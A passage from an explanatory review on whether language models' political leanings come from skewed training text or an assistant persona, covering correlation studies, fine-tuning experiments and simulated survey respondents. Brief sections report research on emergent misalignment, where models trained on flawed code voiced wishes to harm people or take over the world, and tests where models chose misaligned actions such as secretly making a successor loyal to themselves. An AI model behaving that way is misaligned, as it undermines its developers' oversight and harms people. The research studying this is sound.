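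The table gives the left-wing share of the documents that took a side, calculated from the published counts for two of the corpora.

| Issue | Left-wing side | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | 79% | 77% |
| Liberal society | Support | 76% | 75% |
| Free-market economic policy | Oppose | 74% | 73% |
| Restrictive financial policy | Oppose | 71% | 73% |
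| Larger welfare state | Support | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 61% | 59% |
| Law and order | Oppose | 57% | 58% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 54% | 54% |

The text leans left on all eight issues, but by very different amounts. If left-leaning documents always took the left-wing side and right-leaning ones never did, a single weight of 69 percent for RefinedWeb would produce 69 percent on every issue. The actual figures range from 54 to 79 percent, so the sides are less united on some issues, or they write about different things. There is some evidence that they write about different things, since in the partisan documents, subjects like renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights were more typical of the left, and taxation, gun laws and Christianity were more typical of the right.

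Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' stances on the same issues. They used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in several versions, including its negation and its opposite, paired each version with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each pairing, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A score of 1 means a model consistently supports a policy, and −1 means it consistently opposes it. They scored the documents on the same scale by subtracting the number opposed from the number in support and dividing by the total of the two.

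The scores of models and corpora had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3's base model, the correlation was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. After the model was trained on the example conversations, its correlation with them was 0.96. Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb was 0.88. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to Pythia's many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairs in the average involve OLMo 3, so the average mostly reflects one model family.

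The training text and the model's opinions already match closely in OLMo 3's base model, so post-training can't be the only source of the match. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes most of it. They also state that their correlations do not show that changing the text would change the model.

### Thirty-two court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' opinions with those in their training text and those of the public. They used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. At least 1,500 people per case had chosen between two opinions, one of which matched the Court's decision. In one case, 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the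 COVID-19 pandemic.

Xu and colleagues asked eight post-trained models for their opinions and collected 30 answers per case from each. They then searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. They had Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and used the average rating as the measure of opinion in the corpus. For some cases, they found fewer than 60 usable documents in Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models.

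OLMo-Instruct's correlation with Dolma was 0.63, and that of OLMo-SFT, a version with less post-training, was 0.57. Neither model significantly matched the answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans. Only two of the eight models matched any group of respondents. Llama-3-70B's correlation with Democrats was 0.48, and T0, an older model, matched the public as a whole.

A higher correlation with text than with people could be a coincidence, especially as both correlations use the same answers from the model, so Xu and colleagues used a statistical test designed for overlapping correlations. The answers of the two OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma and two other corpora than with the groups of respondents. Llama-3-70B's correlations with its likely training text and with Democrats did not differ significantly.

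The poor match with respondents is a problem for a simple version of the skew explanation. If a corpus were just a mixture of Democrats' and Republicans' opinions, weighted toward Democrats, its opinions should resemble those of Democrats. If the two parties' answers were uncorrelated across cases but equally spread out, a mixture that is 64 percent Democratic would correlate at 0.87 with Democrats' answers. Xu and colleagues found that the corpora differed from the respondents, so the mismatch comes from the text or its measurement, not only from the models. People who write about court cases may hold different opinions from other members of their party, and articles about a case may concentrate on aspects that the survey question leaves out.

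Xu and colleagues found no significant match with two post-training datasets. But they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, so this result is weak evidence about the influence of post-training.

### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

With only eight issues, even a high correlation is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia.

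The way Ceron and colleagues score the issues also raises the correlation. Left-leaning text gets a positive score on the four left-wing policies, such as a larger welfare state, and a negative score on the four right-wing ones, such as restrictive migration policy. Two left-leaning sources will therefore tend to have the same four positive and four negative scores, and will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common.

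An imaginary model shows how large this effect is. Suppose it takes the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal firmness, so its answers contain no information about on which issues RefinedWeb leans more strongly. Using the document counts, its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, higher than Falcon 2's 0.88. A firm left-wing persona would answer this way, so Falcon 2's result fits a persona at least as well as it fits skewed text.

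Scoring every issue by support for its left-wing side would solve this problem. The imaginary model would then have the same score on every issue, so its scores would show no relation to any corpus. A real model's scores would be related to its training text only if the model leaned furthest left on the issues where the text does. Ceron and colleagues give one piece of evidence of this kind, since most of the models have their weakest stance on law and order, where the text also generally leans little. On migration, where RefinedWeb and the Pile are almost evenly divided, Pythia leaned slightly toward restriction and the other models leaned against it.

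A shared left lean is a less likely explanation for the results on court cases. If a model matched a corpus only because both lean left, it should also match Democrats, whose answers to the same 32 questions lean left, but most of the models did not.

Neither study shows that a model resembles its own training corpus more than other corpora. The four pre-training corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. OLMo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.95 with the Pile, so the model's correlation with the Pile must be at least 0.76. That is higher than Pythia's correlation with the Pile, even though Pythia was trained on the Pile and OLMo 3 was not. Similarly, six of the eight models that Xu and colleagues tested significantly matched the same three corpora, although only the two OLMo models were known to have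 been trained on any of them.

This would be expected if all large corpora contain much the same web text, but it could also come from how the opinions were measured. In both studies, a post-trained language model judged the opinions in the documents. If the model's own opinions influence how it judges ambiguous documents, every corpus will appear to share them, and so will other models with similar post-training. Human checks limit this possibility but don't rule it out. In the study of court cases, the correlation between Llama-3-70B's ratings and human ones was 0.68, which leaves room for a consistent bias. Comparing the models' answers with people's ratings of the documents for a few cases would show how much of the match depends on the judge.

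A persona could also match the corpus, as in the invented country, simply by having views typical of the people who wrote most of the text.

### A test of size

Correlation doesn't measure the size of a lean. In the invented country, skewed text produced deviations of 7.5, 4.5 and 6 points on the three policies. If a model's deviations were 45, 27 and 36 points, they would correlate perfectly with those figures, even though the text would account for only a sixth of the model's lean.

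A better test would fit a straight line to the size of the lean on each issue. Let the lean be the percentage of answers or documents on the left-wing side, minus 50. The line is then

model's lean = a + b × corpus's lean

For a pure predictor, a is 0 and b is 1. Random answers lower b but leave a at 0. For a persona that takes the left-wing side regardless of the text, a is high and b is close to 0. The table applies this to the figures for RefinedWeb.

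| Imaginary model | a | b | Left-wing answers on the environment | Left-wing answers on migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure predictor | 0 | 1 | 79% | 54% |
| Predictor that answers half the questions at random | 0 | 0.5 | 65% | 52% |
| Persona that is 95% left-wing on every issue | 45 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Equal mix of the pure predictor and the persona | 22.5 | 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

Like the proportionality test, this test has to use a base model's own probabilities. On all eight issues, most documents in RefinedWeb and the Pile are on the left-wing side, so post-training that always favours the most common answer would make a pure predictor look like a left-wing persona. Topics where most of the text is on the right-wing side would be the most informative, because a predictor should lean right on them while a left-wing persona should still lean left.

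Finding such topics requires more detailed measurements. Ceron and colleagues asked the models about 239 specific proposals but scored the documents on only eight broad issues. A corpus can favour a larger welfare state and still contain mostly criticism of free childcare. Scoring the models and the documents on the same proposals would give far more than eight points for the line, and researchers could count words as well as documents. Many proposals would have few relevant documents, so researchers would need larger samples or have to search the whole corpus, as Xu and colleagues did.

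Another test is to compare models from one developer whose training corpora are skewed by different amounts. Ceron and colleagues also sampled the data for OLMo 2, the generation before OLMo 3, and found that 73 percent of partisan documents in its main pre-training corpus leaned left, compared with 64 percent for OLMo 3. If each side's documents always took that side's position, a pure predictor trained on the older corpus would give left-wing answers about 9 percentage points more often. Ceron and colleagues report very similar patterns for the two generations but do not test for a difference of this size. The OLMo 2 model they used was also almost twice as large as the OLMo 3 model, so a fair comparison would need models of equal size.

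## Experiments that change the mix of opinions in training

A model's opinions can match its training corpus without coming from it, for example because the model has a left-leaning persona that happens to agree with left-leaning text. Researchers can rule this out by training copies of one model on different mixes of opinions and keeping everything else the same. If the copies then give different answers, the mix is the cause.

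Questions on topics absent from the new text are the most informative. If a model only memorised which answer goes with which question, new text about policy 1 would leave its answers on policy 2 unchanged. A predictor that infers who is writing should change its answers on both. Suppose further training on documents that discuss policy 1 but not policy 2 raises the weight on group A in the invented country from 65 to 90 percent. Predicted support for policy 2 should then rise from 59.5 to 67 percent. It should not rise above 70 percent, the level of support in group A.

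If the model has a single persona with fixed opinions, the new text should not change its answers about policy 2. But training may replace one persona with another. If the new text turns the model's character into a member of group A, its answers on policy 2 will also move toward A's, possibly past 70 percent, because one person with firm views can be more one-sided than a whole group. A change on untrained topics is therefore evidence against a fixed persona, but it is consistent with both an inferred author and a persona that training has reshaped.

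### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

Liu and colleagues ran a detailed experiment of this kind with the Pew questions in OpinionQA. They compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They put half of each set (the covered questions) into the training data and held back the other half (the uncovered questions).

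The researchers produced 25 rewordings of each covered question and paired each rewording with one group's most common answer. They made eleven versions of the data, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points. The examples didn't show which group an answer came from.

The experiment used three base models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and five training paths. Every path began with training on example answers, and one stopped there. The others added comparisons, which teach a model to prefer one group's answer to the other's, or rewards for choosing a particular group's answer, or both in either order. The last stage of each path used an uneven mix, and any earlier stages used equal shares.

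The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first group's, out of those on which it matches either group's. If 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic and the agreement score is 85 percent, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table shows averages over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10 to 90 percent, calculated from the published scores. Average amplification would be 25 points for a model whose answers always matched the majority in its training data, and −25 for one whose answers didn't depend on the mix. The last column gives confidence after training on equal shares, from 0 (probability spread evenly over all the options) to 1 (all of it on one option).

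| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence at equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 15 points | −5 points | Below 0.25 |
| Examples, comparisons | 17 points | −7 points | About 0.7 |
| Examples, rewards | 9 points | −8 points | About 0.5 |
| Examples, comparisons, rewards | 4 points | −10 points | Above 0.9 |
| Examples, rewards, comparisons | 13 points | −9 points | Nearly 0.8 |

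On the covered questions, the average score was positive for 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path. On the uncovered questions, the answers moved in the same direction as the mix but by a smaller amount. Most of the movement came as the first group's share rose from 30 to 70 percent, and the scores levelled off beyond that range.

The amplification on covered questions persisted when Liu and colleagues added up to five general-knowledge questions for every opinion example, and when they started from models already trained as assistants instead of base models.

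The effect weakened when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The agreement score then followed the mix closely, though the models were still nearly certain of each answer. With a 70 percent Democratic mix, a model that reasoned first would answer about 70 percent of the questions firmly as a Democrat and the rest firmly as a Republican.

### How much of the amplification is real

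The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so a model that has learned a mixture of opinions appears to hold firm ones. If a model learned a 60/40 mix perfectly, it would score 100 percent, an apparent amplification of 40 points, although it had exaggerated nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on examples, 60 percent of them Democratic, scored 72 percent. The main results are therefore no more one-sided than a faithful predictor's would be.

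In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. The amplification shrank on all five paths, most of all for the models trained on examples only, but it did not disappear. They concluded that the amplification doesn't result from looking only at the top answer.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the second score compares the model with the two groups' real survey answers and not with the training mix. It uses the same Wasserstein distance as Santurkar and colleagues' similarity score:

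score = ½ + (distance to group 2 − distance to group 1) ÷ (2 × distance between the groups)

On a question with two options, 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans might say yes. The training data contain only each group's most common answer, so a mix that is 60 percent Democratic has 60 percent yes answers. A model that reproduces this exactly is 20 points from the Democrats and 40 from the Republicans, and the groups are 60 points apart. Its score is 0.5 + (40 − 20) ÷ (2 × 60), or 67 percent, which looks like 7 points of amplification. If the parties are closer, with 55 and 45 percent saying yes, a model with the same 60 percent yes rate scores 100 percent. Liu and colleagues note that the parties answer many of the study's questions similarly.

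A better check would compare the average probability that a model gives the first group's answers with that group's share of the training data. The confidence figures are a partial substitute. A model that divides its probability evenly between two answers has a confidence of 0 if there are two options and 0.5 if there are four. After training on examples in equal shares, the models' average confidence was below 0.25, so they were about as undecided as a faithful predictor should be. The experiment doesn't establish that training distorts the mix for this path.

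When training included comparisons, models trained on equal shares still agreed with each group on about half the covered questions, but they were firm about most of their answers. A faithful predictor would have been undecided on every covered question. This firmness resembles the machine bias that Boelaert and colleagues described, but here it came from a balanced mix. Training on comparisons could also explain some of the firmness of commercial assistants, since developers use it for them too.

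### Answers to the uncovered questions

The eight uneven mixtures were on average 25 points away from equal shares. Averaged over all models and paths, agreement on questions not covered in training moved away from 50 percent by about 22 points for party, 20 for religion and 10 for education. Party and evangelical faith presumably come with more tightly linked opinions than a college degree does, so learning some of a Democrat's answers gives more information about the rest than learning some of a college graduate's.

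This pattern would appear whether the model infers an author or has a persona that becomes a Democrat. In both cases, the effect would also level off, because once the model answers entirely as a Democrat, further Democratic examples add nothing. It would still guess wrong on some questions, because Democrats' opinions only partly predict one another.

Liu and colleagues also report a result that fits neither account well. When they reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers 1, 2, 3 in place, the effect of the training on covered questions reversed in most cases, so that a larger Democratic share produced fewer Democratic answers. The models had largely learned which numbers to pick, whereas a model that had acquired Democrats' opinions, by whatever route, should have picked the same content in either order.

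A habit of preferring high-numbered answers could spread to uncovered questions without the model inferring anything about the author. On 67 percent of the covered religion questions, evangelicals' most common answer had a higher number than everyone else's. If the same is true of the uncovered questions, a model that learned only to prefer high numbers would agree with evangelicals on 67 percent of them. That is 17 points above an even split, compared with an average movement of about 20 points for religion. Shuffling the options during training would remove this possibility. Until somebody does that, the movement on uncovered questions is weak evidence about authors or characters.

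If the effect survived shuffling, adding one Democratic answer to the prompt could help distinguish the two accounts. After training on equal shares of Democratic and Republican text, that answer should shift the model's other answers more if the model imitates a mixture of authors than if it plays a single character with some Democratic and some Republican views.

The experiment provides little evidence about any opinions the base models already had, because before training all three chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, whatever its content. Finished assistants trained on examples alone ended up within 2 points, on average, of the base models trained the same way. The differences were larger with comparisons or rewards, especially when most of the answers were Republican. An existing left lean in the assistants might explain this.

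But how much a model's opinions resist new data depends heavily on the training method, so resistance alone is not evidence of a persona. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a preference for one party and then tried to remove it. Training on a second round of examples, split roughly equally between the two sides, brought even the most partisan versions back to the middle. When training used comparisons between answers, the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some training sequences that included rewards could not bring them back with any mix. The preference was equally strong at the start in every case, so its persistence came from the method.

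A lean can also pass from one model to another through text without political content. Liu and colleagues took pairs of trained models with opposite preferences and had each one answer 5,000 questions from a test of general knowledge, common sense or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on these answers, which is known as distillation. On average, the smaller models inherited their teacher's preference, even when the teacher had only solved mathematics problems. The effect was small. The teachers in a pair differed by 63 points in agreement on covered questions and 29 on uncovered ones, while the smaller models differed by 1 to 6 points. Since developers often train on the output of earlier models, counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents could miss part of what causes a lean.

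### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), on real political writing, which combines arguments, style and many topics in a way survey answers do not. They assembled six collections of similar size from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets and Reddit forums, and trained a separate version of each model on each collection. They then placed each version on the Political Compass, where both scales run from −10 to 10.

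The models generally moved toward the politics of the text they were trained on, whether left-wing or right-wing. RoBERTa changed the most after training on left-wing Reddit forums, moving from 2.97 on the authoritarian side of the social scale to 3.03 on the libertarian side. Most changes were much smaller. On the social scale, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. On the economic scale, news text moved it more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text.

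Feng and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the leanings from a model's original training are hard to alter. They also tried training on larger collections and making more passes through the text, but neither pushed RoBERTa toward the ends of the scales. A pure predictor would behave the same way, because more left-wing text should bring its answers closer to those of the people who wrote it, and the average contributor to a left-wing forum doesn't score −10.

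The study now has mostly historical value. Both models are small, and later work showed that a model's habit of agreeing or disagreeing strongly affects its Political Compass score. The direction of the changes is still informative because the versions differed only in the added text. But partisan news and forums cover most political topics, so the results can't show whether a change on one topic carries over to others.

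### Corpora written before a given date

The original training text still influences a model after further training. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers trained a modern model further on old texts, but readers could still tell its output from authentic period prose. Only training a new model from scratch on nothing but old books guaranteed no modern influence.

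Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reports that the Ranke-4B family was trained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a larger model, TypewriterLM, which they trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98 percent of that text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library.

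These models come close to the ideal experiment for testing whether a model's opinions come from skewed text or an underlying persona. A narrow group of people wrote Harvard's nineteenth-century books, and library catalogues list many of them by name, so researchers could measure who wrote the text on each topic. If prediction itself produced a character with modern progressive opinions, that character should also appear in TypewriterLM. If the text determines the opinions, TypewriterLM should write about votes for women or the British Empire as those nineteenth-century writers did.

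Luo and colleagues tested the models' general ability and knowledge of events, but not their opinions. Models trained on old text assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates than to descriptions of earlier events, while the probabilities from a modern model hardly varied with the date. The knowledge of such models therefore reflects the period of their training text, so their opinions probably do too, but this has not been tested.

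An opinion test would have to avoid two kinds of contamination. First, modern text can slip into the corpus. For example, the model Talkie-1930 could name the US president in 1936, six years after its supposed cutoff. Second, post-training can bring in modern attitudes, because developers usually rely on current assistants to write or judge the examples. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this second kind by building every example reply from words in a pre-1913 source, though a modern assistant wrote some of the questions. There were also no scientific opinion polls in 1913, so the model's opinions would have to be compared with those in the books, not with the public's.

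### Narrow training with broad effects

The strongest evidence that training on one topic changes answers on others comes from assistants. In 2025, Betley and others trained a model to write computer code with security flaws. Its answers in conversations unrelated to programming then began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since reproduced it with other models and other kinds of bad data, such as wrong medical advice. The model that gave nineteenth-century answers after training on archaic bird names is a harmless example of the same effect.

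Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat looked for a political version in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each three times in dry academic prose, from a free-market, a left-wing and a balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible and did not touch on any other subject. They then trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

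The copy trained on free-market answers moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and the copy trained on left-wing answers moved to the left by a similar amount. Even preferences about food and holidays shifted, but answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The copy trained on balanced answers ended up somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1, which suggests that the balanced answers on economics were to the right of what the assistant would normally say.

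Several checks support the result. The pattern was the same when the models chose between two fixed answers, so it doesn't depend on another model's judgment of their replies. Training on practical business questions produced about three-quarters of the effect. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-wing copy kept about half of its shift. It remained to the left in all ten political categories, while the right-wing copy remained clearly to the right in only two.

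The size of the effect is less certain. On the Pew questions, a score for partisan leaning changed only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and to 0.07 after left-wing training. The shifts on unrelated topics were also weaker in Gemma-3, a smaller model from Google, particularly the shifts to the right.

Training a model to express a preference does not always give it the political views associated with that preference. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen assistant to support teams from coastal areas and another to support teams from the South. On nine political questions, both copies became less certain than the original and their answers shifted in similar ways, instead of one becoming liberal and the other conservative as expected. Supporting a southern team may be too weak a clue to a person's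 politics, or the training may have disrupted the model's usual answers.

Marks and colleagues explain these effects with personas, treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. On this view, someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, so the Assistant becomes more malicious in general. Their best evidence comes from a variation in which the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. The model still learns to write it but doesn't become broadly misaligned. A person who supplies flawed code on request, perhaps for a lesson, need not be malicious. The code is identical in both cases, so the broad change must depend on what the reply implies about whoever wrote it.

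But a good predictor also infers a hidden author. Andreas's small network learned to distinguish three types of encyclopedia author without labels, and it had no character of its own. A predictor trained on 200 free-market answers should infer that the writer is probably on the right and predict the writer's other opinions accordingly. On this reading, training has changed the author that the model assumes by default, and the word "persona" adds nothing to the explanation.

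The two readings differ mainly over how far the change should go and what else can produce it. If the model only infers an author, showing it the same answers in a prompt should have a similar effect to training on them. Graham and colleagues tested this by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the answers as examples to follow. The examples reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other topics, the right-wing examples had little effect, and the left-wing ones had less effect than training did.

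This somewhat favours the persona reading, because the prompt changed how the assistant wrote about economics without changing its apparent identity. But the comparison is uneven, since five examples are much weaker evidence about an author than 200, and an assistant's earlier training may stop it from writing offensive text in response to a prompt.

The free-market copy's most extreme replies are hard to explain as good predictions. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions about social groups, 28 percent of its replies contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. Some of its replies on race went well beyond what one would expect of the typical academic economist. The copy also scored higher than the original on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views (0.31 compared with 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1). Part of the change was therefore a general tendency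 to take extreme positions, not a move toward one kind of author.

The character a model infers from its training text need not be a standard partisan. A copy trained on a classical-music lover's snobbish opinions gave right-wing answers about transgender people but left-wing ones about the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that the training evoked a haughty music professor, whose views don't all match one party's. They attribute the effect partly to a persona but leave open whether a single identity inside the model produces it.

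These results make it plausible that commercial assistants acquire their lean indirectly, from material that a classifier of political documents would mostly label neutral. Developers train assistants on polite, careful replies about cooking, programming and workplace problems. Graham and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work, written in the style of a human resources consultant who emphasises structural causes. This copy's average shift to the left on other topics was about 90 percent as large as that of the copy trained on left-wing economics.

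### Text about AI systems

The experiments with assistants all start from a model already trained on web text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the corpus from the start of training. They trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9 percent of the documents. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model's training and behaving well for the other's.

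They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to the developers' intentions, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

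| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to the other questions, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over. The matching questions are a weak test because, for each one, the model was trained on about 2,800 documents describing similar situations and the preferred choice. The textbook questions are a better test, although they concern the same kinds of risk.

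The effect of the good examples also persisted after identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on more text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, so an assistant's behaviour doesn't follow in a simple way from the content of the corpus.

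None of the questions concerned party politics, but the result makes it harder to separate skewed text from personas as explanations. The added documents changed how the base models wrote as an AI, which is a trait of a character, but the trait came entirely from the text. It came from what the text described, not from its writers' opinions or their share of the corpus. If web pages often describe chatbots as progressive, a base model told that it is a chatbot might give progressive answers for that reason alone, even if conservatives wrote many of those pages.

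The weighted sum over groups of authors applies when a model predicts what an ordinary writer would say. It leaves out what people say about AI, which a model also draws on when it writes as an AI. Researchers could measure the difference by asking the same base model the same political questions twice, once prompting it to answer as a chatbot and once naming no speaker.

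## Tests that tell the model who is writing

Researchers can also test the two explanations without retraining a model, by telling it who is writing, as in the example of the Kansas farmer's letter. If skewed text is the whole cause, the lean should shrink. If the model has a unified persona, its answers should still differ from the real opinions of such writers, in the direction of the persona's own views.

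Most studies of this kind test whether models can stand in for survey respondents, which is a more practical question. They usually report the size of the errors and less often their direction.

### Simulated voters and group labels

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), an influential early test, gave the base model GPT-3 backstories of real survey respondents and had it predict how each person voted for president. The simulated Republican share was 1.3 points too low for 2012, 4.5 points too low for 2016 and 6.0 points too high for 2020. A left-leaning persona should have lowered the Republican share every time, but the errors don't consistently favor either party.

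But three elections can't rule out a weak pull from a persona. If a persona shifted 10 percent of the votes to the Democrat, regardless of who the voters were, a true Republican share of 45 percent would come out as 40.5 percent. That error is as large as the one for 2016, and other errors could have hidden it in 2020.

Santurkar and colleagues tested labels on a wider range of opinions by having models answer 500 contentious Pew questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jews. They gave the label as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short self-description or as an instruction to pretend. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the named group's. But the match usually improved by about the same factor for every group, so a model that had represented some groups better than others still did.

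Even these modest gains are probably overestimates. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues used whichever of the three formats brought the model's answers closest to the group's real answers. Suppose the label had no effect and the format changed the similarity score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Picking the best of three would still raise the average score by about 0.04.

The similarity score also doesn't show whether a model's simulated answers are too far to the left or too far to the right. If a model matches liberals better than conservatives even with labels, it may have a liberal persona, or it may be giving simulated conservatives answers that are too far to the right.

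According to the French reading note, labels barely changed the answers in the study of machine bias by Boelaert and colleagues. A persona that stays the same whatever the label would explain this, but not the random direction of the errors. Post-training can also hide a real response to a label by pushing the probabilities of answers closer to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a label lowers a base model's support for a policy from 80 to 70 percent, and post-training raises the odds to the fifth power. The figures become 99.9 and 98.6 percent, so a change of ten points shrinks to about one.

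*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples simulated with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

Further training on a group's own writing gives a model much more evidence about who is writing than a label does. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, each further-trained version of Phi-3 learned from 11,000 to 20,000 examples from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. The average distance from the group's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.198 for these versions and 0.219 for the version that only received an instruction. The further-trained versions were closer for eight of the ten groups.

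Part of this advantage may come from more varied answers rather than more accurate opinions. Lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.6 raised the trained versions' distance to 0.223, a larger change than the difference between the two methods. The instruction, in contrast, made answers less varied. When Phi-3 answered as a liberal, it gave the same answer in every valid attempt on 17 of the 193 questions, compared with 10 when it had no instruction. Liberals were also the only group that the model matched less well with the instruction than without it.

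The error was therefore still sizeable even with thousands of posts. Williams and colleagues suggest that Reddit may contain too little text by some groups, such as older people and people from the Middle East. Those who post there may also differ from the rest of their group, and the same problem affects labels.

### Why a true label can leave the lean in place

A model can treat a label as fully reliable, use it correctly and still lean almost as much as it did without the label. In the invented country, groups A and B are the same size, but A wrote 65 percent of the text. Suppose that 60 percent of B and 30 percent of A live in the countryside, and that rural members of each group write as much as its other members.

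Among the rural public, B outnumbers A by two to one, so support for policy 1 is 46.7 percent. But rural members of the two groups write almost equal numbers of documents, because members of A write more wherever they live. A perfect predictor that knows the writer is rural therefore gives 54.1 percent support, which is 7.4 points above the rural public's level. Without the label, its prediction differs from the whole public's level by 7.5 points. The label moves the prediction 8.4 points in the right direction, but the correct answer also moves by 8.3 points.

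Telling the model more facts about the writer removes the lean. In the table below, each fact is twice as common in one group as in the other, and the facts are independent within each group. The figures are the model's support for policy 1 minus that of real people who fit the same description. The persona always supports the policy and supplies 10 percent of the answers.

| Facts about the writer | Facts typical of B: pure predictor | Facts typical of B: with persona | Facts typical of A: pure predictor | Facts typical of A: with persona |
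|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points | 11.3 points | 7.5 points | 11.3 points |
| 1 | 7.4 | 12.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

If a model still leans 7 or 8 points to one side after being told who is writing, that lean could come from a pure predictor given one fact about the writer or from a persona given ten. A single measurement with a short label is therefore no evidence for a persona. As the model is given more facts about the writer, the remaining lean goes to zero only if the model is a pure predictor.

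The persona's remaining effect levels off at 7 points for group B and 2 for group A because it is a tenth of the distance between each group's support and the persona's 100 percent. A researcher should therefore look for the same share of this distance in every group, not the same number of points.

Real descriptions of a writer contain less evidence than they seem to. Income, education and occupation are correlated, so together they provide less evidence than three independent facts would. The model may also have reason to doubt a description, since a novelist in a city may have written the words attributed to a farmer.

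### Portraits by outsiders

A lot of text about a group comes from people who don't belong to it. Suppose members of A wrote half of the text that presents itself as B's opinions, and they put B's support for policy 1 at 10 percent instead of the true 30. A pure predictor would then give 20 percent, which is 10 points too low, even though it usually leans toward more support.

Caricature of this kind makes conservatives too conservative and progressives too progressive. Bang and colleagues' simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones, which fits this pattern. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave 18 models profiles of respondents to a large US election survey and compared the predicted policy opinions with the real ones. On every issue, the predictions depended heavily on the respondent's party and much less clearly on anything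 else. They were much less accurate for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans, as one would expect if the models mostly gave Republicans the standard Republican answer.

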